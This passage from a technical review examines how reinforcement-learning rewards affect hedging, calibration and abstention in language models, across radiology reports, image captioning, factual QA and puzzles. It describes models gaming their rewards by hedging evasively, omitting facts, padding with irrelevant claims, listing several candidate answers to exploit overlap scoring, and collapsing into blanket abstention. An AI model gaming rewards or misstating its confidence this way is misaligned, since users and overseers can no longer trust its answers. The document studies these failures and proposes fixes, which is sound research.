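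In one example that Delbrouck and colleagues chose, the imitation model wrote that pneumonia "would have to be considered", while the radiologist had reported no acute change. The later model left out the pneumonia, which removed a false alarm along with the hedge, and scored 52.6% instead of 26.0%. But recall was only 3% to begin with, so we can infer little from the experiment about how reinforcement learning would affect a model that already hedged well.

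Chen and colleagues found the opposite change in their own model, UR2-MLLM, which uses hedges as a cue to look again at part of the image. To teach it this, they rewrote sentences in about 1,300 training examples so that each contained a hedge followed by a second look. They then used GRPO with rewards for format, agreement on 14 medical labels, consistent reasoning, and second looks that fit the text. None of these rewards counts words shared with the reference.

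The radiologists used "appears" 2.03 times per thousand words, while the model used it 4.34 times after SFT and 8.11 times after GRPO. The corresponding rates for "suggestive of" were 0.49, 2.17 and 4.74. Rewarding the model for second looks could encourage it to keep the phrases that introduce them. When Chen and colleagues removed that reward, the rate of "appears" fell to 6.65, still well above the SFT rate, so the reward accounts for only part of the increase.

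Hedging increased but did not clearly improve. GPT-4o rated 50 outputs from each model on how well their hedges fitted the evidence, and the average rose from 2.38 to 2.56 out of 5. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

*CURV* (2025), the source of Chen and colleagues' original reasoning examples, also ends with reinforcement learning on several rewards and aims to teach appropriate levels of diagnostic confidence. Chen and colleagues compared the two systems on word overlap and medical accuracy, neither of which measures whether a system hedges in the right places.

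None of these radiology experiments isolates the effect of an overlap reward on hedging. The two projects that trained on overlap report no measure of hedging. Delbrouck and colleagues combined a reward for labeled findings with BERTScore, and Chen and colleagues didn't reward overlap.

### Whose doubt is it?

Even a model that reproduced every hedge in its references would express someone else's uncertainty. A radiologist may write "possible pneumonia" because the image is ambiguous, and state flatly that a rib is broken because the fracture is obvious. A model that makes the same flat statement may have missed the fracture and guessed. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* that models trained on the wording of reports learn to reproduce radiologists' confidence rather than express their own.

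Doctors also hedge for reasons other than probability. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts of outpatient notes with the versions that clinicians signed. In the passages they reworded, clinicians introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it in 3,135. Some of these changes surely reflected medical judgment, but clinicians in an earlier study said that phrases such as "low suspicion" can also protect them legally. That protection is irrelevant to a model, and copying the phrase would make the model's hedges less informative.

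Models also make many more mistakes than the radiologists they imitate. In the tests by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, the reference report supported only 42% of their model's sentences. If the model hedged 15% of its sentences, the rate in Lunguage, and every hedge fell on an unsupported sentence, about three-quarters of the unsupported sentences would still be unhedged. Matching the radiologists' hedging rate would therefore leave this model badly overconfident.

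Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead trained the model, a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, to state its own confidence from 0 to 10 after each report. They scored the report against the reference with GREEN, which gives a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and rewarded the stated confidence $p$ (rescaled to the same range) in proportion to

$$s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p).$$

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with a partial score in place of a right-or-wrong outcome, and its expected value is highest when $p$ equals the expected $s$. Only the confidence tokens affected the training, so the model couldn't increase its reward by writing different reports.

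| Method | ECE | Correlation with GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for confidence, no training | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| SFT on the GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| GRPO with the logarithmic score | 0.106 | 0.431 |

Before training, the model assigned about 90% confidence to reports that averaged 0.26 on GREEN. SFT corrected most of the overconfidence but barely improved how well the model's confidence separated its better reports from its worse ones. GRPO improved both. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which can in principle undo the effect of a proper scoring rule, but here the model still became much better calibrated.

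The gains were smaller when the model rated each sentence separately, with ECE falling from 0.438 to 0.239. Of the sentences that the trained model rated at least 8 out of 10, the reference report supported 56%, compared with 42% of all sentences. A doctor could use these ratings to decide which sentences to check first, but couldn't safely skip checking the others.

The reference still determines what counts as correct, so the model learns to predict whether the radiologist's report will agree with it. If the radiologist missed a nodule, training penalizes the model for confidently reporting it. Three doctors also rated the sentences in 50 of the model's reports, as a check that didn't depend on the reference report. Their average ratings correlated with the model's confidence at 0.069 before training and 0.268 after.

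## When a reward punishes only false claims: hedging as an escape

Most of the rewards so far penalize doubt or give it no credit. A reward that only deducts points for false claims has the opposite flaw, because a model can avoid deductions by hedging or leaving things out. Suppose a model is captioning a photo of a café and gives a 70% probability that the awning is red. By that estimate, "a red awning" has a 30% chance of being false. "A red or orange awning" is less likely to be false, and "the awning is possibly red" is hard to call false whatever the color. A caption that doesn't mention the awning can't be wrong about it.

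When a model is 70% confident that something is red, "possibly red" is honest. But the phrase protects the model from a penalty just as well at 99% confidence, when "red" would carry almost no risk. Hedging at 99% is evasive because it makes the caption harder to fault but less informative.

### How ClaimDiff-RL scores a caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-32B, Alibaba's image-and-text model, to write long captions. The researchers first fine-tuned it on captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for two million images. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, sampling eight captions for each.

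Gemini 3 Pro also acts as the judge. It compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, such as the number of chairs, and checks each one against the image. It can find that either caption is right, or both, or neither, so a true detail doesn't lose reward for being absent from the reference. Each error has a severity weight of 1 for style, 1.25 for an omission or 1.6 for a false claim.

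The simpler of the two rewards they tried is

$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{1.6\,D},$$

where $E$ is the total weight of the caption's errors and $D$ is the number of differences. The other reward, called relative, compares the caption's errors with the reference's.

If the judge lists ten differences and the caption is wrong about one of them, $R$ is 0.9. If vague wording leads the judge to find no error, $R$ rises to 1, although the reader learns nothing more. The researchers added two countermeasures.

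The first is an instruction to the judge to count hedges such as "possibly A" or "A or B" as errors when the image clearly shows something, but to accept them when the image is truly ambiguous.

The second is a program that counts hedges in the caption and reduces the reward if there are too many:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hedges and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance of one per 90 words. A 180-word caption can therefore contain two hedges without a penalty. A third multiplies the reward by 0.905. Two hedges over the allowance reduce the reward by 18%, and five reduce it by 39%.

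### What the counter-measures miss

The program looks for phrases such as "seems", "might be", "roughly" and "hard to tell", and for alternatives between nouns, colors or numbers. For example, it should catch "a man or a woman" when both are equally plausible. Such a phrase expresses honest doubt, but beyond the allowance it receives the same penalty as an evasive hedge.

An excess hedge can also lower the reward about as much as a false claim. For an otherwise perfect caption with ten differences, one excess hedge gives a reward of 0.905 and one false claim gives 0.9. Once the model has used its allowance, hedging improves the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 95% chance of being false. With five differences the threshold is 48%, and with twenty, hedging never improves the expected reward. The threshold therefore depends on how many differences the judge lists, which has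 little to do with how unsure the model is.

The instruction to the judge draws a finer distinction, but bases it on whether the image is clear, not on whether the model could make it out. If the awning is plainly red and the model can't distinguish red from orange, an honest "red or orange" counts as an error, while a guess of "red" counts as correct. On clear images, the reward therefore encourages guessing, just as exact match does. That may be acceptable for captions, where vague wording is unhelpful even when it reflects real uncertainty, and where further training can improve the model's perception. It would be worse for questions about facts the model never learned.

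The researchers tested the phrase-counting penalty separately. With the relative reward, hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the words without the penalty and 0.89% with it, or about 3.5 and 1.8 hedges in a 200-word caption. The lower rate is just inside the allowance.

The penalty changed little else. On 160 images with human-written captions, the model trained with the penalty made 1.52 false claims and left out 0.80 facts per caption, compared with 1.60 and 0.76 for the model trained with the same reward and severity weights but no penalty. The number of false claims didn't rise when the model hedged less, though we might have expected it to if the missing hedges had been hiding many false claims. But the test doesn't show which hedges disappeared. The paper also gives no hedging rate from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the model learned to hedge from the reward or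 from Gemini's captions.

### Saying less

The researchers also trained the captioner with judges that gave each caption one overall score from 0 to 10. False claims fell quickly, but missing facts rose and the captions became much shorter, especially when the judge had no reference caption. The researchers told these judges to penalize strategic hedging, and to penalize false claims more than omissions, so the captioner could avoid false claims with a smaller penalty by leaving facts out than by hedging. On a separate captioning benchmark, the F1 score for object counts fell from 44.1 before this training to 37.0 with a reference and 31.1 without one. The relative reward raised it to 49.8.

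Listing errors one by one doesn't remove the trade-off, but it lets developers adjust it. These are the results for the relative reward with three sets of severity weights, before the hedging penalty:

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

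Gemini wrote the training captions and the references, and was the judge in both training and this benchmark, so the captioner may partly have learned to write captions that Gemini scores highly. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's benchmark labels and found 87% of them correct. GPT-5.2's counts for the same captions correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for false claims but only 0.33 for missing facts.

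*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes question-answering models that also reduced their errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding the number of claims restored the detail, but rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not. This may be because the original answers contained so many false claims that the judge kept preferring the short ones.

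*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes credit for detail from the start. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, its reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{better than the base model's answer}].$$

A response with one supported claim scores only 1/2 on the first term, while a response with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82. But adding another claim raises that term on average only if the claim's chance of being supported is above the term's current value. At 0.82, a model that is 75% sure of a fact does better on this term by leaving it out, or by hedging it so that the claim extractor doesn't count it. The second term lowers that threshold by rewarding each additional supported claim.

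However, rewarding detail can lead to padding. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a reward of this form and found that 36% of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. The reward had counted these claims as correct.

### Naming every candidate

Overlap rewards usually discourage words like "probably", but they can encourage a model to hedge by listing several possibilities. *CoRe* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries for a video platform, using a relevance score that mildly favored shared words. The model learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the extra keywords matched more of the videos that users had clicked. The researchers responded by penalizing length.

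Token F1 has a similar loophole. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a 50% chance of being the reference answer and "Sydney" 40%. The expected scores are:

| Output | Score if it contains the right name | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.50 |
| probably Canberra | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| Canberra or Sydney | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Canberra, Sydney | 0.667 | 0.60 |

The bare list scores best, and it beats a single name whenever the second candidate is more than half as likely as the first. The hedge that includes which city is more likely, by the model's estimate, scores worst. An overlap reward can therefore discourage an honest hedge and encourage an evasive one on the same question. Exact match removes the incentive to give the bare list, since it scores the list 0.

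### Hedges in the reasoning

A developer who finds penalizing hedges too crude might reward them instead, at least in the reasoning before the answer. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) considered this in *CEDAR-GRPO* but decided against it. They were training models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence, as in diagnosing an illness from its symptoms. They rated how easily a model could fake each of seven features of good reasoning that they might reward. They judged uncertainty markers, such as "likely" and "might", to be high risk because a model could add them without reasoning any better. The rating did not come from a training run.

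They settled on a composite reward that averages three scores, one for a correct answer, one for explaining more of the evidence, and one for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation instead of the reverse. After training, they used a language model to count the uncertainty markers in the reasoning of one of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on ten sets of questions not used in training.

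| Training | Markers per reasoning trace | Question sets with more markers than before training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | – |
| Correctness reward | 0.92 | 5 of 10 |
| Composite reward | 1.37 | 9 of 10 |

The correctness reward had no consistent effect. Hedging markers increased on five question sets, decreased on four and stayed the same on one. These markers were in the reasoning, not in the answers given to users. The answers were usually a label, a number or a short fact, which left no room to express doubt. The result fits the earlier finding that reasoning models can express doubt in their reasoning and still give a definite answer.

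Salimi and colleagues interpret the increase in hedging markers under the composite reward as a sign that the model learned to acknowledge uncertainty, but it could have other causes. The counts aren't adjusted for length, and a model that explains more of the evidence may write more. Reasoning from evidence to explanation also tends to produce phrases such as "this suggests", which count as markers. The researchers didn't check whether the markers appeared on the steps most likely to be wrong, so we don't know whether the additional hedges were informative.

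### Telling the two kinds of hedge apart

A hedge is warranted if the model is unsure of the claim, and evasive if the model could have stated the claim flatly with little risk of error. Both kinds of hedge can use exactly the same words, so a reward based only on the wording can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them also requires an estimate of the model's confidence that doesn't come from the wording.

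*ClaimDiff-RL* already samples eight captions for every image, which could be used for such an estimate. If seven describe the awning as red and the eighth as "possibly red", the hedge is probably evasive. If four describe it as red and four as orange, "red or orange" is a fair report of what the model can tell.

A model can make the same mistake eight times, so agreement between samples isn't enough. The reward must also depend on whether the hedged claims were true, measured over many captions. If the claims a model marks "possibly" are right 99% of the time, the model is withholding information and its hedges should lose reward. But if only half of them are right, the hedges help readers decide what to check.

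## Rewards that pay for admitting doubt

A developer can score doubt as a separate outcome instead of judging hedges by their wording. In the simplest version, "I don't know" earns less than a right answer and more than a wrong one.

### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

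$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda,$$

which is above 0 only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating this rule in test questions, though they chose the threshold first and calculated the penalty from it. The last four columns give the expected score of answering for four values of $p$.

| λ | Threshold | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
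| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 20% | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0, this is an ordinary correctness reward, so any guess that might be right beats abstaining. At λ = 0.25, one right answer makes up for four wrong ones, so a guess with a 40% chance of being right is worth making. At λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so even a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses on average.

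Some studies fix the score of a wrong answer at −1 and vary the reward $r$ for abstaining. Answering is then better when the probability $p$ of being correct exceeds $(1+r)/2$. This threshold is 25% when $r$ is −0.5 and 75% when $r$ is 0.5.

### Models trained with a penalty for errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. One reward gave −1 to everything except a right answer. The other gave abstentions 0, which corresponds to λ = 1. The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and a language model judged the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read the pages:

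| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Raising the score for abstaining from −1 to 0 led the model to give about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On the hardest questions, where almost no training method produced right answers, the model trained with a score of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time. The SFT model and the model trained with a score of −1 got nearly all of those questions wrong.

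Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving the threshold from 50% to 75% replaced about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones with abstentions. If a model judged its chances well, between 50% and 75% of the answers it gave up would have been right, and 63% were. The move from 25% to 50% fits this pattern less well, because only 13% of the answers given up were right. The model with the 25% threshold had therefore been answering questions it should have declined. This check is rough because it uses net differences between separately trained models.

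Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This version was trained on that quantity, so we would expect it to score highest. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the version with a reward of 0.5 would score higher.

The same reward can make a weaker model stop answering. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each table cell lists the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

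| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, with no option to abstain, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. A model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by answering everything if its accuracy was above the threshold and nothing if it was below. Granite came close to doing this. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds, so answering everything would always have scored better than abstaining on everything. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

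On open-ended mathematics, Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25, it abstained on none, presumably because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first using supervised fine-tuning on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a wider range of penalties. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which the model must work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. With a penalty of λ = 0, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, it got under 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With λ = 20, which sets the threshold at 95%, it abstained on everything.

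When the λ = 1 model abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it the same question again. This raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%, which means it could solve many of the puzzles it had abstained on if given another attempt.

They also told eleven leading models about penalties as high as 100 points. Most abstained less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of their answers wrong. The researchers conclude that only training can fix the problem, which is too strong as a general rule because at least one model responds to stated scoring. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers would count.

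### A penalty added to exact match

Yang and colleagues, whose search agents nearly stopped abstaining when trained on exact match, also trained agents on a repaired version of that reward. Because the new version still compares strings, it is the closest test of a repaired overlap reward. On ordinary questions, a right answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the passage that supports it and 0.25 if it hasn't. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −0.1. Answering therefore earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 9% with the passage, or 29% without it. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, abstaining earns 1.

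On the seven ordinary question sets, Qwen2.5-7B trained with this reward answered 34% of questions correctly and 46% incorrectly, and abstained on 20%. When trained with exact match as the reward, it answered 36.5% correctly and 61.6% incorrectly, and abstained on 1.9%. The full method, which adds SFT on successful searches and a bonus for finding evidence, reduced wrong answers further, to 39%.

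The deleted-evidence questions and the penalty both contributed to the abstaining. When Yang and colleagues set λ to 0 in the full method, the agent still abstained on 20.6% of questions without evidence, compared with 1.4% after training with plain exact match. With λ = 0.1, it abstained on 37.6% of questions without evidence, but also on 27.8% of those with evidence available. Llama-3.1-8B separated the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% of questions without evidence and 25.0% of those with it.

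### Scoring a stated confidence

An abstention reports only which side of a threshold the model is on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability $q$ that its answer was right. Their method, RLCR, adds a Brier score to the correctness reward. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the squared gap averages $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The expected reward is then

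$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is smallest when $q = p$, so the model scores best by stating the honest probability. The remaining term, $p^2$, rises with $p$, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives a reward of 0.91 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, an average of 0.49. Stating 100% averages 0.40, and stating 50% averages 0.45.

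The reward needs the correctness term. With the Brier score alone, the model could give an answer it knew to be false, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer at 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. The logarithmic score has the same problem even with the correctness term, because its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer at 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberate error at 0% confidence would score 0.

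Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of them. The model wrote its answer in a separate marked block, which they checked by exact match. The table compares their reward with an ordinary correctness reward, and with a second model trained to predict when the first was right. The last two columns average the results on six other datasets.

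| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE, other data | AUC, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-trained model's ECE equals its error rate and its AUC is 0.50, as would happen if it reported full confidence in every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by about one point. Unlike the repairs to preference training that Leng and colleagues tried, it also improved how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On other data, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which is still large.

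RLCR also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Dropping the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE to just 0.09.

### From a number to a hedge

A program can score a confidence number without interpreting prose. A hedge is harder to score, but it can mark the one doubtful date in an otherwise reliable paragraph, which a single number for the whole answer can't do. RLCR doesn't train the prose at all, so a model could write "The bridge collapsed in October 1940" and put 40% in the confidence field, and anyone who saw only the sentence would take it as fact.

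*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains a model using a reward based on how well a reader can use its text to predict the answers to related questions. The model first learns to include statements of confidence in its text. During reinforcement learning, a reader, or a model standing in for one, receives the text and a related question, then assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer.

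Suppose the related question is whether the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in November, and the model has a 70% chance of being right that it did. If a flat statement makes the reader 99% confident, the expected reward is −1.39. If "probably" makes the reader 70% confident, it is −0.61. When the model is 99% likely to be right, the flat statement averages −0.06 and "probably" averages −0.37. The reward therefore favors "probably" when the model has real doubt and penalizes it when the model hedges despite being nearly certain, whether or not the word appears in a reference.

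However, the model learns how its training reader interprets hedges, and people may interpret them differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each hedge by a range of probabilities that readers might take from it. The method rewrites the model's answers without changing the model. It estimates confidence, for example from agreement among 20 sampled answers, and corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that convey about that much confidence, and a language model adds them to the answer.

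With sampled agreement as the signal, this method lowered ECE, measured from how confident the text sounded, by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA, averaged over five models. It also worked better than asking the models to hedge. But the evaluation favors the method, because the same three language models rated the hedges for the lookup table and judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Yeh and colleagues did check these judges against human ratings.

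Because the rewriting happens afterward, a developer could apply it to a model that overlap training had left without hedges. But the rewriting would need a usable confidence signal, because it can't identify doubtful answers on its own.

### How abstention takes over

Penalizing wrong answers makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge with a simple rule-based check, the model abstained on 96% of questions, got 3.6% wrong and got essentially none right.

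String matching could easily cause this. One CRAG reference is a full sentence saying that the singer Lizzo has never won a particular Grammy. The model answered "0", which the judge accepted but an exact match would reject. If a check accepts only a share $m$ of right answers, answering is worthwhile when $pm$ exceeds the threshold. At λ = 1 and $m = 0.5$, $p$ would have to exceed 100%, so the model should never answer. At λ = 0.1, $p$ only has to exceed 18%, which may be why exact match remained usable with the small penalty Yang and colleagues chose.

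GRPO can also cancel the effect of λ's size, as it probably did with the small reward that Zhang and colleagues gave search agents for abstaining. In a group of one abstention and four wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, whether λ is 0.1 or 10.

Yang and colleagues saw this happen under standard GRPO, where abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 steps. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, an agent should answer whenever it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. They fixed the problem by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Abstention on questions without evidence then rose steadily with the penalty, from 31% at λ = 0 to 41% at 0.05, 42% at 0.1 and 45% at 0.2.

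Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that once answers become rare, GRPO behaves as if λ were 1, with a threshold of 50%, whatever value the developer chose. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, for any λ. A model trained with λ = 3 therefore learns to answer when it has a 60% chance of being right, and a model trained with λ = 0.1 learns to abstain when it has a 40% chance.

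They also describe a collapse that doesn't depend on this division. If half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have 20%, with λ = 4.5, answering everything scores −1.48 on average, abstaining on everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half scores 0.23. Training makes the model less likely to answer because answering the hard questions loses so many points. If its decisions on different questions share the same parameters, it also becomes less likely to answer questions it knows.

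The model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability $a$, the reward's effect on whether it answers is proportional to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when $a$ is one half and about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.001. The KL penalty should pull the model back toward its original behavior, but its effect contains the same factor and so shrinks too. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from −1.48 toward 0, so training appears to be going well.

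Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model used its first token to choose whether to answer or abstain. On 500 questions it knew well, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten steps in all three runs, though the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. The median stayed near 100% in a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, so that signal had caused the model to abstain on the easy ones.

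A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered.

Wei and colleagues trained with a similar reward and saw no such collapse. Che and colleagues point out that Wei's team used λ = 1, which GRPO's rescaling leaves unchanged, and suggest that retrieved pages may have given answering a positive average reward. The second reason doesn't cover the tests without retrieved pages, where Qwen2.5-7B started with more wrong answers than right ones but after training still answered a third of the questions, most of them correctly. It may have helped that Qwen2.5-7B reasoned before deciding whether to abstain, unlike the models that had to decide with their first token.

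Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model always answers and reports a confidence, and the developer applies the threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. They train with a Brier score plus a correctness reward, as RLCR does, but give correctness twice the weight. With equal weights, raising an answer's chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, which does little to encourage improvement on hard questions. Doubling the weight on correctness increases that gain to 0.11.

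This training raised the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so they didn't test confidence stated in words. RLCR tested that, with the equal weights.

### Repairing an overlap reward

These results suggest a way to keep a string-comparison reward without penalizing doubt. The earlier question about Australia's capital, with "Canberra" as the reference, can serve as an example.

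One option is to score only the answer. The model puts its answer, such as "Canberra", in a marked block, and the program ignores any hedge outside it. Search-agent developers already train this way, so we know it works for accuracy. Hedges outside the block may survive training, but that is a shaky inference because GRPO can still discourage them indirectly. Long answers have no single block to score. The closest equivalent for them is the keyword reward of Jiang and colleagues, half of which ignores every word except the reference's main terms.

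**Confidence can be scored separately.** The model states a probability with its answer, and the reward includes a Brier score for that probability. Damani and colleagues tested this with exact match, and it may not carry over to token F1. If the reward is $s - (q-s)^2$, where $s$ is the F1 score and $q$ is the stated probability, the best $q$ is the expected overlap, not the chance of being right, and the expected reward falls as the score becomes less predictable. The bare list "Canberra, Sydney", which already beat the single name by 0.60 to 0.50 under F1 alone, would now beat it by 0.56 to 0.25. Exact match avoids this, provided the references list enough acceptable wordings. Otherwise the model will learn to understate its confidence, because right answers in other words count as wrong.

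Training should include some questions that have no answer, with "unanswerable" as the reference. Yang and colleagues tested this with exact match, and Song, Shi and Zhao tested it in mathematics. The reference should depend on whether the question itself has an answer, because labels based on the model's past mistakes, as in R-Tuning, go out of date. When Wei and colleagues gave full reward for abstaining on any question that the original model had failed 256 times, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2% to 32.7%.

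Combining this step with the previous one is an inference. "Unanswerable" would count as an answer like any other, with its own confidence score, and the model's ignorance would appear only as low confidence. That should avoid the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, because the model could not give a general-purpose "I don't know" during training.

An application can turn the model's confidence score into words after the model answers, with λ setting the threshold for giving the answer. If the model returns "Canberra" with 55% confidence, an application with λ = 0.25 can show the user "It's probably Canberra", and one with λ = 3 can display "I'm not sure". Che and colleagues tested the threshold and Yeh and colleagues tested the rewriting, but on different models, and neither model was trained with an overlap reward.

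Refusals need their own references, because a low confidence number doesn't show whether a request is harmful. A developer could make the single word "decline" the reference for the answer block and leave the explanation outside it unscored. Exact match would then give a refusal that explains the danger the same score as a stock apology. This is also an inference, because the studies that trained with separate credit for doubt used factual questions, mathematics and puzzles, not harmful requests.
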